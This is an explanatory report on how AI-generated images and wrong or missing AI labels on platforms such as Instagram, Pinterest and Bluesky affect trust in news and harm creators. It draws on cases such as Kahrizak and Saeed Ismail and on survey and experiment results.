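News agencies distributed manipulated photographs before AI image generators existed. Reuters withdrew all 920 photographs by Adnan Hajj in 2006 after he had thickened the smoke over Beirut in one of them. In 2008 AFP distributed a Revolutionary Guards picture with an extra missile added to hide a misfire, and The New York Times exposed it within a day. These examples include only fakes that somebody caught. The Mahabad picture seems to have escaped notice for years, and there may be others that nobody has found, so a list of corrections cannot show how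 reliably the industry finds its mistakes.

The case against open correction is that it advertises an error many readers would never have noticed. A small extension of the model of trust shows when this objection has force. In that model, an exposed fake lowers a reader's confidence that an outlet is careful from 90% to 31%. Suppose that careful outlets openly correct 90% of the fakes they publish and careless outlets correct 30%. The reader's confidence then depends on what the outlet does and on whether the fake would have come out anyway:

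| | Outlet corrects openly | Outlet stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Others expose the fake** | 57% | 6% |
| **Nobody else finds the fake** | 57% | About 90% |

With these invented numbers, correcting a mistake greatly helps an outlet if the mistake would have become public anyway, and hurts it if the mistake would have stayed hidden. An outlet that cared only about its reputation would therefore be tempted to say nothing about a fake that nobody else had spotted. But silence would leave its readers with a false belief, which is a good reason to correct the mistake even if the outlet loses some trust.

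Outlets that had used SalamPix pictures were unlikely to be able to keep this secret, because the agencies had sent kill notices to their clients and Der Spiegel had publicly named other affected outlets. The top row of the table applies to these outlets.

Corrections also have limited reach. A note under an old article will mostly reach people who reopen it, and other newsrooms can miss corrections too. In March 2026, Annie Lab (2026) found that at least six Taiwanese outlets, including SETN, FTV and Liberty Times, had published an AI-generated picture of Maduro in a solitary cell. Fact-checkers at Colombia Check had debunked the picture two months earlier.

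The accounts of the SalamPix affair by Baig and Kietzmann, The Decoder and Kaptur describe removals, corrections and blocked suppliers, but they include no audience surveys or before-and-after readership figures. The coverage of the Maduro picture reports an apology but includes no measure of how readers received it. These cases therefore cannot show how much trust the outlets lost, or whether their openness restored any of it.

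### The Kahrizak morgue

An exposed fake can also damage people who had nothing to do with it. During the crackdown of January 2026, Iranian security forces killed thousands of protesters, and many bodies were taken to the Kahrizak forensic centre, south of Tehran. Euronews' *Video of bodies outside Tehran morgue raises alarm about Iran crackdown* (2026) describes a video, verified by AFP, in which people search among dozens of bodies in black bags. EBU Spotlight's *Iran crackdown* explains that Eurovision News authenticated other footage by matching a brick wall and a blue sheet to earlier clips. Eurovision News had previously identified a logo on some of the body bags as that of Tehran's main cemetery.

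Iran's state broadcaster also reported from Kahrizak. A Factnameh analysis published by ASL19 (2026) used this report, and documents shown in it, to estimate how many bodies had arrived on 8 and 9 January. Evidence of the deaths therefore came from both the protesters' side and the government's.

Government supporters used a synthetic picture of the morgue to try to discredit a genuine photograph of a young woman mourning at Kahrizak. Pro-government accounts also called the genuine photograph AI-generated. France 24's *How AI-generated images are being used to deny the massacre of protesters* (2026) describes how its journalists matched a brown-and-beige wall in the photograph to two verified videos and found the white building behind her in a satellite image. These matches placed her in front of the entrance to a large building with a red roof.

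The fake gave people some reason to look carefully at other pictures from Kahrizak, but hardly any reason to doubt the deaths. People make fake pictures of real events as well as invented ones, and the verified videos did not depend on the fake.

Alimardani and Rigot see the same danger in the image of blood-soaked Tehran streets that Eyal Yakoby posted in April. BBC Verify and Full Fact debunked it, but Alimardani and Rigot argue that the debunking gave the government a discredited fake to use against all documentation of the January killings. They do not quote an official who used it this way, so the Kahrizak case is better evidence. The same effect can also hurt Iran's government. Alimardani told PolitiFact that exposing the synthetic schoolbag picture from Minab had given "ammunition" to people who denied the bombing happened.

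Leaving such fakes uncorrected would not solve the problem, because people who want to deny an event can look for them too. A correction can do less harm if it also presents good evidence that the event took place. France 24 included such evidence for the mourning woman, but DW did not for the SalamPix gunman. Baig and Kietzmann list the faults in his shoes and hand without mentioning the evidence that security forces did kill protesters that month. Some of that evidence does not rely on pictures, such as the 1,350-page record of the crackdown, with names, that the Human Rights Activists News Agency has compiled.

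## Cases of photographers and other creators wrongly labelled

France 24's journalists showed that the picture of the mourning woman at Kahrizak was authentic, but photographers who post their own work usually have to answer an AI flag by themselves. Sometimes the flag comes from the platform itself. The best-documented case began in May 2024, when Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and Threads, introduced a "Made with AI" label.

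### What triggered "Made with AI"

Meta added the label when users declared AI content or when its software found an AI signal in the file. Photographers soon saw it on pictures they had taken themselves. One of them, Peter Yan, asked the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, why his photograph of Mount Fuji had the label. Yan wrote that he had used no generative AI, "only Photoshop to clean up some spots". But PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* reports that he had removed a rubbish bin with a generative tool, which he may not have thought of as AI.

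The photography site then edited pictures in different ways and uploaded them to Instagram, along with some synthetic images. The table combines those results with the longer list in PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024).

| Uploaded image | "Made with AI" label |
|---|---|
| Photograph, speck removed with Photoshop's Generative Fill | Yes |
| Photograph, speck removed with the Spot Healing Brush, Content-Aware Fill or Clone Stamp | No |
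| Photograph, dog replaced by a kitten with Generative Fill | Yes |
| Photograph, lamppost removed with Lightroom's Generative Remove | No |
| Image from DALL-E or Adobe Firefly | Yes |
| Image from the online version of Stable Diffusion | No |
| Image from Meta's own generator | Yes |
| Screenshot of an image from Meta's generator, visible AI mark included | No |

Metadata explains Instagram's labelling better than the size of the edit does. Generative Fill wrote a C2PA record into the file, and the record named Firefly, Adobe's image generator. Generative Remove also used Firefly, but it was still in early access and wrote no such record. When PetaPixel pasted a photograph edited with Generative Fill into a new document and saved it again, Instagram added no label.

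Instagram's "Made with AI" label appeared on a scan of an old 35mm photograph by Pete Souza, a former White House photographer. According to PetaPixel's *Meta is ‘Evaluating’ After Backlash Against Instagram’s ‘Made With AI’ Tags*, Souza suspected that Adobe had changed its cropping tool, so that he now had to "flatten the image" before saving it as a JPEG. Nobody seems to have confirmed this. If he was right, a file could trigger the label without any AI edit.

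Souza said Instagram practically forced him to keep the label, according to heise's *Meta labels real photos as AI-generated*. The label later disappeared from his picture and from Yan's. Yan had complained publicly to the head of Instagram, who replied, but most photographers can't count on that. They could instead avoid the label by stripping the metadata, as PetaPixel had done, but people posting fakes could do the same.

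Meanwhile, many synthetic images on Meta's platforms had no label. heise describes groups full of AI-generated "tiny houses" with impossible staircases and dishwashers under the sink. Because the label depended on metadata, it was most likely to appear on images from people who used mainstream software and left the metadata intact, including honest photographers.

### How Meta changed the label

On 1 July 2024, Meta replaced its "Made with AI" label with "AI info", which users could click for an explanation. In a statement quoted in PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024), Meta admitted that the labels "weren't always aligned with people's expectations and didn't always provide enough context". It gave retouching as an example of a minor edit that had triggered the old wording. Meta later submitted the episode as a case study to the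 Partnership on AI, a non-profit group that publishes guidance on synthetic media. The group's summary, *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, says the labels on lightly edited content had surprised many creators.

The new wording was vaguer but still put retouched photographs and fully synthetic images under one label. In September 2024, Meta announced a second change, which PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) describes as less penalising to photographers who use an AI feature on a real photograph. By early 2026, according to a Meta help page, the "AI info" label appeared on the post itself if a signal showed that AI had created the image. If the signal showed only that AI had modified the image, viewers had to open the post's options menu to find out.

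This would have spared Yan a visible label. It presumably also moved the notice off photographs with much larger changes, such as PetaPixel's kitten.

In 2026, Instagram's label, now called "AI Content", was again appearing on photographs edited with ordinary tools, such as the background remover in the design program Canva, according to *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (gen-ai.news, 2026), a summary of a report by The Verge. Some AI-generated images still had no label. The article suggests that Meta's software may have misread metadata or traces of processing, but the cause is unclear.

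Wrong labels became more damaging on 2 December 2026, when Meta began requiring labels on realistic AI-generated images as well as on video and audio. Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, explains that Meta will limit the reach of undisclosed AI content and stop recommending repeat offenders to new accounts. Minimally edited images are exempt. Instagram acknowledged that its systems "may not always get this right", and Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, warns that stricter enforcement could produce more false positives.

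A creator whose post loses reach can ask for a review or declare that AI made the content. The second option is a bad one to offer someone whose photograph is authentic, because a photographer who needs a post to be seen that day may be tempted to make a false declaration. Viewers would then see a wrong label that the photographer appears to have confirmed.

### Whether creators should disclose AI editing

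Meta argues for labels on the grounds that people want to know how an image was made. Instagram repeated this in December 2026, saying users had told it that transparency about realistic content mattered to them. PetaPixel's tests also support disclosure. The same Photoshop tool removed a speck of dust and replaced a dog with a kitten, and viewers cannot verify from a photographer's assurance alone that an edit was minor.

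Creators reply that the label depends on the editing technique, regardless of its effect on the image. The Clone Stamp can remove the same speck without triggering a label, and a skilled retoucher can use it to remove a person. Fstoppers, a photography site, called the label a "scarlet letter" for people who use AI responsibly, though it agreed that journalists should never edit with such tools. Being associated with AI also bothers many photographers because they object to companies training image generators on their work without permission.

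Adobe proposed a compromise. Andy Parsons, who runs its Content Authenticity Initiative, told PetaPixel that platforms should say "made with" or "generated by" AI only when an image is wholly AI-generated, and should let viewers open the full record of edits for everything else. Adobe sells editing tools, so it has a commercial interest in keeping prominent labels off its customers' work. YouTube instead puts a prominent label on videos with photorealistic content that AI has generated or meaningfully altered, and mentions slight alterations only in the expanded description.

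YouTube's rule is better for viewers because it would visibly label the kitten, but it is harder to apply, since somebody has to judge which alterations are meaningful. Adobe's rule would be easier to automate, but a photograph with one crucial invented detail would have no visible warning.

### Hand-drawn art and a rejected contest entry

Pinterest began labelling images worldwide on 30 April 2025. Pinterest's *Introducing Gen AI Labels* (2025) explains that the company reads metadata and also runs its own detectors on images with no obvious marker. Its label, "AI modified", covers both generated and edited images. The detectors may help explain why Pinterest labelled a larger share of AI posts than most other platforms in Indicator's audits, but they can also wrongly label people's images when the files contain no trace of an AI tool.

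Illustrators' work has also been wrongly labelled. 404 Media's *Pinterest Is Drowning in a Sea of AI Slop and Auto-Moderation* quotes an artist, Min Zakuga, who said the label had appeared on artwork from 10 to 13 years earlier, before modern image generators existed. Another illustrator, who sells work on Etsy as "100% hand-drawn", found the same label on new Pins. Drawings are not photographs, but the error is the same and may cost the artist more, because buyers are paying partly for the fact that a person drew the picture.

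People also make these mistakes without software. According to *Guilty Until Proven Innocent*, from the photography blog PhotoWorkout, an Australian photographer lost a place in a competition because judges thought a genuine iPhone picture looked "a little AI-ish". A film photographer had a black-and-white picture removed from a forum after enough users became convinced that it was AI-generated. By the blog's own account, human suspicion led to both decisions, so better detectors might not have prevented them, although the blog presents both cases as failures of AI detectors.

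### Saeed Ismail's blanket

In May 2025 Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old in Gaza, posted a photograph of himself on the social network Bluesky and asked for help feeding his family. A pseudonymous user called Rev. Howard Arson, with more than 20,000 followers, noticed the words "pealistic" and "spfcation" on Ismail's blanket. Image generators often garble text, so Arson concluded that Ismail was an AI creation built to collect donations.

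The blanket was real. In Gizmodo's *The Rise of AI Is Making Life Even Harder for Real People*, Ismail said his mother had bought it at a market in northern Gaza before the war. Alimardani and Rigot point out that cheap textiles often carry misspelled English because manufacturers use the text as decoration. Ismail posted more photographs and a video of the blanket, but the accusations continued.

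Gizmodo's reporters then held a video call in which he walked around the room, showed them the view from his window and gave them his Palestinian identity document. GoFundMe, the site hosting his appeal, said it had verified the campaign. Arson took down the claim but told Gizmodo he was still very sceptical, and declined to give his own name.

Arson gave a good explanation of how he might have gone wrong. He said that someone who spends time where half the images are synthetic may assume the same proportion everywhere. As an invented example, suppose garbled text appears in 20% of synthetic images and 1% of authentic photographs. A picture with garbled text then has a 95% chance of being synthetic if half of all images are synthetic, but only a 51% chance if 5% are. Someone who overestimates the proportion of synthetic images can therefore make an unfair accusation based on a reasonable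 clue.

A similar case was resolved more clearly. Sahar AlAjrami, also in Gaza, appeared in a photograph wearing sandals with a panda logo and the words "HAPPY LUCKY rlorE DNUI". Arson had thought that picture was fake too, until he found the same sandals in a Libyan shop's Facebook listing from June 2022. The listing was convincing because it came from a stranger and was older than the first widely used image generators. Ismail had supplied almost all of his evidence himself, so anyone who already thought he was a fraud could dismiss it.

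### Why individuals have a harder time proving it

The New York Times could name its photographer when ERFI called its picture fabricated, and CBC could point to Reuters. Ismail had no editor or agency to vouch for him, and he told Gizmodo that people believed his accuser because they saw Arson as trustworthy. A newspaper can also publish other stories while it answers an accusation about one picture, but a contest judge or a buyer of hand-drawn art is assessing authorship itself.

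Creators cannot prove directly that AI was not involved, so they have to document how they made the picture. The strongest evidence for a photograph is usually the raw file, which holds the camera's sensor data before ordinary processing, together with the frames taken just before and after it. To fake this evidence, a forger would have to make a consistent series of files as well as one convincing picture. According to PhotoWorkout, World Press Photo, a major photojournalism competition, requires both the raw file and the neighboring frames. Film photographers can show the negative, and illustrators can keep sketches and layered working files.

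This evidence is easy to create, but it has to exist before the accusation. Photographers must save in raw format, store large files for years and keep frames they would normally delete. Many have no similar evidence for phone pictures or older work. They may also have to give unpublished material to a stranger.

Signed provenance metadata can stay attached to the picture, so the photographer does not have to answer each accuser separately. But a platform may remove it, and a manufacturer may revoke the certificates, as Nikon did. In the case of Meta's label, metadata caused the problem. Yan's raw file could have proved that Mount Fuji was there, but it would not have removed the record of an AI edit from the version he posted.

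Identifying information can endanger people who document a war. Alimardani and Rigot recommend apps such as ProofMode and Tella, which let witnesses encrypt the identifying data attached to their evidence and control who receives it. Such an app could help show where and when Ismail took a picture, but his accusers could still ignore the proof.

### Appeals against labels

Pinterest has offered appeals since it introduced its labels. The Etsy illustrator told 404 Media that Pinterest removed the label after each of three appeals, which took 24 to 48 hours each, but kept labelling new Pins. Zakuga described a "horribly long process" in which artists must prove that they did not use AI and may still lose.

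Meta now lets creators request a review when it limits a post's reach. In the 2024 accounts, Yan and Souza got results after speaking out, but the accounts show no sign of a formal procedure. Bluesky also has an appeals process, but it covers decisions by the company's moderators, so it offered Ismail little help against another user's accusation. PhotoWorkout says most photography contests have no standard procedure.

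None of these platforms seems to have published how many AI labels creators contest or how many it removes. Even a high success rate for appeals would be hard to interpret, because people with good evidence are more likely to appeal. If a post gets most of its views on the first day, most viewers will already have seen the wrong label by the time a platform removes it 48 hours later.

### Lost work and reported distress

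The clearest documented losses are the rejected contest entry and the picture removed from the forum, though both come from one blog's brief account. The Etsy illustrator spent time on three appeals and said the label undermined a brand built on using no AI, but gave no sales figures. PetaPixel wrote that Meta's label had sullied respected photographers' reputations, but named no lost clients or jobs. Fstoppers raised the hypothetical question of whether a bride might sue a wedding photographer over the label.

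Ismail's distress is well documented, but the effect on his income is not. Gizmodo reports no drop in donations, and Alimardani and Rigot wrote in July 2026 that he was still raising money. Some donors may have stayed away because of the accusation, but no one could count them. Another Gazan, the teacher Hany Abu Hilal, repeatedly lost his Bluesky accounts, but the stated reason was spam, so his case is not evidence of harm from an AI flag.

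Molly Shah, an activist in Berlin who talks to people in Gaza every day, told Gizmodo that her most distressing conversations were often about lost accounts or accusations of fraud. She said people who had lost almost everything still had their identities, and being called fake attacked their identities too.

Meta's December rule should make it easier to measure how much reach authentic photographs lose. The company will know which photographs were affected, how long each review took and how many views the posts received afterwards. Outsiders will be able to judge the damage only if Meta publishes those figures.

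## What users say they fear from each error

Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked people how wrong labels would affect their trust, first in small discussion groups and then in a survey. In both, more people feared unlabelled synthetic images than wrongly labelled photographs, but many thought the two errors were equally bad.

### Eighteen people discuss labels

The researchers held five online focus groups of three to five people between December 2024 and February 2025, with sessions averaging 74 minutes. Of the 18 participants, 12 were from the EU and six from the United States. AI labels had been a small part of most participants' experience online, and some had never heard of them. Many liked the idea, partly because they worried about older or less experienced relatives. One feared that a misleading page would someday trick their grandmother.

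Half of the participants said they would think less of an image with an AI label. A wrong label would therefore make them think less of an authentic photograph, but only one group raised this problem before the moderators did. When the moderators explained both errors, a few participants were surprised that a real photograph could get an AI label.

When asked which error was worse, half of the users chose unlabelled synthetic images, because these could misinform people or frighten them with invented crimes and disasters. A few argued that wrongly labelled photographs are easier to authenticate, since people may already know about the event or can find other pictures of it.

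This argument works for events that many people photographed. Alt News, for example, used a second picture of the Minab graves to identify the cemetery. But Saeed Ismail had no photograph of his blanket taken by a stranger, and the people who photographed blood on a pavement in Shiraz could not safely show the street around it. Looking for other pictures also exposes fakes, because nobody else would have pictures of an invented explosion in a city centre. The argument is therefore a weak reason to worry less about one error than the other.

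One group became more worried about false positives when it considered historical photographs. Members agreed that wrong labels could make people question events such as the Holocaust or the 9/11 attacks. One member said, "That's another doom I haven't thought about until now," and the study took its title from that remark. Both events are so well documented that a few wrong labels would give an honest doubter little reason to reject either one. The danger is greater for events with only a handful of surviving pictures, because nobody can go back and take more.

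Participants also feared that a wrong label could make a politician look dishonest or an artist look like a fraud. One group wanted creators to be able to appeal, as some platforms now allow. A few thought errors could damage trust in a newspaper that published the image, especially if a normally credible outlet passed off synthetic images as real. One of them was fairly forgiving and said, "Errors do happen, but if they happen multiple times you start questioning about it." The reader in the earlier model of trust was much harsher and lost most of their confidence in an outlet after one proven fake.

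Many users said that seeing wrong labels would make them trust the labels less, though some would tolerate an occasional mistake and others wanted none. A few said they would lose trust faster if an "obvious" AI image had no label. These users misunderstood how most labels work. A platform that reads metadata does not analyze the picture itself, so it can miss an absurd image as easily as a convincing one.

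Half the participants also suspected that whoever controlled the labels might use them to push an agenda. Someone with this suspicion could see a wrong label on a news photograph as deliberate censorship, and might not believe an apology that blamed a technical fault.

These discussions can show the reasons people give, but not how common each view is. "Half" means nine people, who heard one another's answers. Sixteen of the 18 participants scored in the top third of a scale measuring positive attitudes to AI, so they were probably more comfortable with the technology than most people.

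### Which error survey participants thought worse

In April 2025 the same team surveyed 1,354 people from the EU and the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The survey was mainly an experiment on whether labels change belief in social media posts. The researchers then asked several opinion questions of the roughly 900 participants who had seen labels.

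Nearly half of respondents (47.5%) said the two errors were equally bad. Among the rest, about twice as many thought unlabelled synthetic images were worse (33.6%) as thought wrongly labelled human-made images were (17.4%).

A platform could not set its labelling policy from these answers, because the researchers did not ask how much worse one error was than the other, or how many of one kind people would accept to avoid the other. Of the two invented platforms in the earlier calculations, one labels freely and the other labels only on strong evidence. If 10% of images are synthetic, the free-labelling platform makes 55 errors per 1,000 images and the cautious one makes 79, so someone who thinks the errors equally bad should prefer the free-labelling platform. If only 1% are synthetic, the totals are about 51 and 17, and the same person should prefer the cautious one. They would still prefer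 the free-labelling platform only if they considered a missed fake more than six times as bad as a mislabelled photograph.

Despite their concerns, 75.7% of participants wanted to see AI labels on real platforms, and 13.5% did not. Most had also agreed that users lose trust in a labelling system when they notice either error. People who expect errors to damage trust do not necessarily want to abandon labels, since they can want a warning system that they don't fully trust.

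### Suspicion of labels that were correct

The researchers had divided the people who saw labels into two groups. One group saw labels on all 12 synthetic images and on none of the 12 human-made images. For the other group, four synthetic images had no label and four human-made images had one, so a third of all the images were mislabelled. The researchers then asked both groups whether they thought they had seen each kind of error.

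| Participants who believed they had seen | All labels correct | A third of images mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled synthetic images | 67.3% | 72.0% |
| Wrongly labelled human-made images | 48.9% | 52.8% |

Two-thirds of the people who saw only correct labels thought the system had missed a synthetic image, and almost half thought it had wrongly labelled a human-made one. The question was suggestive, because just before asking it the researchers told participants that the system "might not always be 100% correct" and described both errors. Without this prompt, far fewer people might have reported a mistake.

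The comparison between the groups is more reliable because both read the same prompt. Suspicion was only four or five percentage points higher when a third of the images were mislabelled, and with about 450 people in each group, such differences could easily be due to chance. Participants' reports of errors therefore had little to do with whether the labels were right.

People who cannot tell synthetic images from photographs would probably answer this way. If a synthetic image looks real to them, a correct label seems wrong, and if a real photograph looks strange, the lack of a label seems wrong. The images in this study may have made such misjudgments especially likely, because the researchers took them from posts that fact-checkers had examined. The authentic photographs included a marsupial glowing under ultraviolet light and Kim Jong Un on a roller coaster with a British diplomat. Ordinary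 holiday pictures would probably have seemed less suspicious.

Even a platform that labelled every image correctly could thus receive complaints about both errors. A platform could not estimate its error rate from the number of complaints, and a fall in complaints would not prove that its labels had improved.

### How confident the public is

More than half of the Prolific participants were under 35, and half described themselves as left-leaning or very left-wing. Larger, more representative surveys have not asked which labelling error is worse, but they do show that many people doubt they can recognise AI-made content. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025 for the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* reports that 76% thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether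 people or AI had made pictures, videos and text. Only 12% were extremely or very confident that they could, while 35% were somewhat confident and 53% had little or no confidence.

Verasight's *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content* reports that in a poll a few weeks later, 57% of 1,509 American adults were at least somewhat confident they could do so, compared with 47% in Pew's survey. Only Verasight's poll found a confident majority, but the two polls used different samples and answer options. In both, the largest group of confident people chose "somewhat", which expresses only weak confidence.

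Confidence is also a poor guide to ability. In a Yale Youth Poll from spring 2026, most Americans were highly confident that they could identify AI-generated images and videos (The Nation, 2026). The pollsters then showed participants two pairs of headshots, one from a stock photo library and the other made with a Google image generator. Among people aged 18 to 34, 80% identified the AI images only half the time, which is no better than guessing. The test was very short, but the result is similar to the 54% accuracy that Pavão found with difficult portraits.

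When unsure about something online, Americans are six times more likely to say they assume it is fake than real, according to a YouGov survey described in Government Technology's *How likely are Americans to assume online content is fake/AI-generated*. News photographers would have reason for alarm if people behaved this way, but in tests by Li and colleagues, the group that overwhelmingly claimed to choose "AI-generated" when in doubt still judged most of the images to be real.

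Pollsters have also asked more about false information that people might believe than about genuine information they might reject. Pew Research Center's *AI images blur reality of Iran war* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 66% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. There is no matching figure for concern about people dismissing authentic photographs. The public may care less about that error, or may have had less reason to think about it, like the focus group participants who were surprised that it could happen.

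### Trust in news that uses AI

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* covers about 2,000 people in each of six countries: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the United States. On average, 62% were comfortable with news made entirely by a human journalist and 12% with news made entirely by AI. 26% were comfortable with journalists using AI to create a realistic image when no photograph was available. The share who expected news produced mostly by AI to be less trustworthy was 19 percentage points higher than the share who expected it to be more trustworthy.

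These answers suggest that an outlet caught publishing a synthetic image would disappoint many readers, even if the image illustrated a true story. They also suggest why a false accusation could hurt an outlet, since it attributes to the outlet a practice most people do not like. But the respondents were judging a general practice, not deciding whether to stop reading a particular newspaper they had relied on for years.

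Frequent suspicion of news outlets was less common than the Prolific results might suggest. About 15% of respondents said they always or often came across news stories they suspected of containing unlabelled AI material. The figure was 30% in Argentina, 17% in the United States and around 10% in Japan and the European countries. Most respondents had this suspicion at least sometimes. The question covered whole stories, including the text, so the answers don't show how often people suspect the photographs.

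Existing distrust may explain some of this suspicion. Among people who strongly trusted the news, 57% thought journalists always or often checked AI output before publishing it, compared with 19% of those who strongly distrusted it. Few people in either group can have seen journalists do this, so many probably answered from their general opinion of the press. A one-time survey cannot show whether worries about AI lower trust in an outlet or whether people who already distrust an outlet expect it to misuse AI.

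Trends over time cannot isolate the effect of wrong and missing labels either, though these errors might have contributed to falling trust. The University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low* reports that the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of almost 100,000 people found that 37% trusted the news and that trust had fallen in 29 of 48 markets. In the same survey, concern about false and misleading information rose four points to 62%, according to The Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media*. Synthetic images became more common over this period, but the institute linked the fall in trust to problems within the news industry, wider distrust of institutions, political polarisation and a shift to less trusted platforms.

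### Trust that people say they would lose

People often predict their own reactions poorly. In the Pew survey, 56% of Americans said they would like an informative news article less if they later learned that AI had written it, and 36% said their view would not change (Pew Research Center, *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*). Respondents had to imagine both the article and the discovery. A real reader might never find out, or might like the article a little less but keep reading the outlet. In an experiment described in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, replacing a news photograph with an AI image changed average demand for the outlet's newsletter very little.

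Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked Prolific participants whether "users" lose trust when they notice mislabelling, so someone could agree without expecting to lose any trust themselves. The question was also about trust in the labelling system. A reader who stops trusting Instagram's labels may trust a newspaper as much as before, or more if they now think the label on its photograph was wrong.

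Users' stated fears can also understate the damage, because people who are misled by an error don't report having seen one. A reader who believes a wrong AI label on an authentic photograph thinks the label has worked, and may blame the photographer or the newspaper. A reader who believes an unlabelled fake has no reason to complain either.

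## Experiments on belief in labelled, unlabelled and mislabelled posts

Experiments can detect damage that people do not notice or report. Researchers show similar groups the same post with a correct label, a wrong label or no label, then compare how many in each group believe it. The survey of 1,354 people by Höltervennhoff and colleagues included an experiment that tested wrong and missing labels on images.

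### Twenty-four posts and three groups

Each participant judged 24 mock social media posts, each with an image and a short caption. The researchers combined two kinds of image with two kinds of claim and used six posts of each combination, such as these:

| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-made image** | Officers saved ballots from arson in Vancouver, Washington | Climate protesters left Hyde Park covered in rubbish |
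| **Synthetic image** | Lady Gaga will appear in the second season of *Wednesday* | A migrant mob stormed a hospital in Birmingham, England |

The fact-checking sites that supplied the posts had too few true claims with synthetic images, so the researchers took synthetic images from false posts and rewrote the captions to make them true.

One group saw no labels, one saw correct "AI-Generated" labels, and one saw labelling errors on two of the six posts in each combination. The researchers rotated the errors so that each post was mislabelled equally often. For each post, participants answered a yes-or-no question about the claim and said how sure they were.

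Participants seem to have treated a label as a sign that the claim was false. They judged false claims with synthetic images correctly 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not, but they also became more sceptical of true claims with labelled images. If the labels had instead made people think harder, either about every claim or only about claims with labelled images, their judgements should have become more accurate.

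Höltervennhoff and colleagues published the coefficients of their statistical model, which give roughly the following estimates for a typical participant and post. The estimates differ from the percentages above by a percentage point or two.

| Claims believed | No labels | All labels correct | A third of images mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim, synthetic image | 16% | 12% | 16% |
| True claim, synthetic image | 45% | 37% | 42% |
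| False claim, human-made image | 28% | 32% | 31% |
| True claim, human-made image | 35% | 37% | 35% |

The effects in the first three rows are statistically significant when the two groups with labels are combined and compared with the group without them, but the effect in the fourth row is not. Labels had no measurable effect on people's confidence in their answers.

The lower belief in true claims with synthetic images probably does little harm to news at present, because few news organisations illustrate true stories with realistic AI images. The third row is more worrying, because labels on other images made real photographs with false captions, an old and common form of misinformation, slightly more convincing. Participants may have assumed that an unlabelled post had passed a check, as in the implied truth effect, or they may have focused so much on AI that they paid less attention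 to older forms of misinformation.

### Sensitivity to the truth

A person can judge more false claims correctly simply by doubting everything. Sensitivity, or d', measures how well someone tells true claims from false ones, separately from any general tendency to say "true" or "false". The formula is:

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

H is the share of true claims that the person believes, and FA is the share of false claims. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1.

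Suppose a cautious reader believes 69% of true claims and 31% of false ones. The z values are about 0.5 and −0.5, so d' is 1. A more trusting reader believes 84% of true claims and 50% of false ones, which gives z values of about 1 and 0, and again a d' of 1. The second reader believes more false claims but is just as good at telling true claims from false ones. Someone who believes 60% of both has a d' of 0.

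In the experiment, participants' average sensitivity (d') was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 in the two groups with labels. Participants were cautious overall, meaning they tended to answer "false". A reader with average sensitivity and caution would believe about 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones without labels, compared with 40% and 25% with them. The loss is about one percentage point on each kind of claim, and the evidence for it is weak, since the p-value was 0.046, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

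The loss may be due to the experiment's design. Half of the labelled posts made true claims, so a label gave no information about whether a claim was true, and treating it as a warning could not help overall. If most labelled news posts in a real feed made false claims, treating labels as warnings could raise d'. The experiment is better evidence that people confuse an image's origin with the truth of its caption than that labels make people worse at judging news.

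Wrong labels also don't explain the fall from 0.47 to 0.41, because d' did not differ significantly between the group with correct labels and the group with errors. People who treat every label as a warning would produce this result, because both groups saw 12 labels, six on true claims and six on false ones.

### When a synthetic image has no label

Missing labels removed most of the protection that labels had given. When the labelling had errors, people believed about 16% of the false claims with synthetic images, the same as with no labels, although four of the six images were still labelled.

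If participants believed the four labelled fakes as rarely as the fully labelled group did, they must have believed the two unlabelled ones about 24% of the time. An unlabelled fake would then be much more convincing on a platform with labels than on one without them. Alternatively, the errors may have made participants take all the labels less seriously, in which case they may have believed labelled and unlabelled fakes equally often. The group averages fit both explanations. The first seems more likely because participants hardly noticed the errors, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues also conclude that people kept relying on the labels.

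An experiment with headlines found a smaller effect. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed 1,976 Americans 16 headlines each, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. In one group, only four of the eight ChatGPT headlines had an AI label. Participants rated the unlabelled ones 0.14 points higher than the labelled ones on a six-point scale combining accuracy and willingness to share. But the unlabelled headlines were rated no higher than they would have been without any labels, so leaving off a label removed a warning without making the headline more believable.

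The two experiments may disagree because one tested images and the other tested text. An image can look like direct evidence of an event, so its apparent authenticity may matter more than that of a text. Altay and Gilardi also ran their first experiment in 2023, when fewer people had seen AI labels and so had reason to draw conclusions from a missing one.

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, measured how correctly labelling a misleading AI-generated image affects belief in its claim. They showed each of 7,579 Americans one post, such as a supposed picture of Donald Trump confronting police officers during his arrest, with or without a label beneath it. Participants did unrelated tasks before saying whether they believed the claim, so the experiment tested more than their immediate reaction.

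In the first of two rounds, an "AI-Generated" label lowered belief in the claim by 0.14 standard deviations, which put the average person who saw it at about the 44th percentile of belief in the group without a label. A "Manipulated" label lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations. In the second round, a label saying that AI had generated the image and that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

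These figures show how much protection people lose when a platform fails to label a fake. They do not show whether unlabelled fakes become more convincing when a platform labels most fakes but misses a few, because each participant saw only one post. Wittenberg and colleagues also used no authentic images, so their results cannot show how a wrong label affects belief in a real photograph. Some participants said they had not noticed the label at first, and people scrolling through a real feed may miss it more often.

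### When an authentic photograph has an AI label

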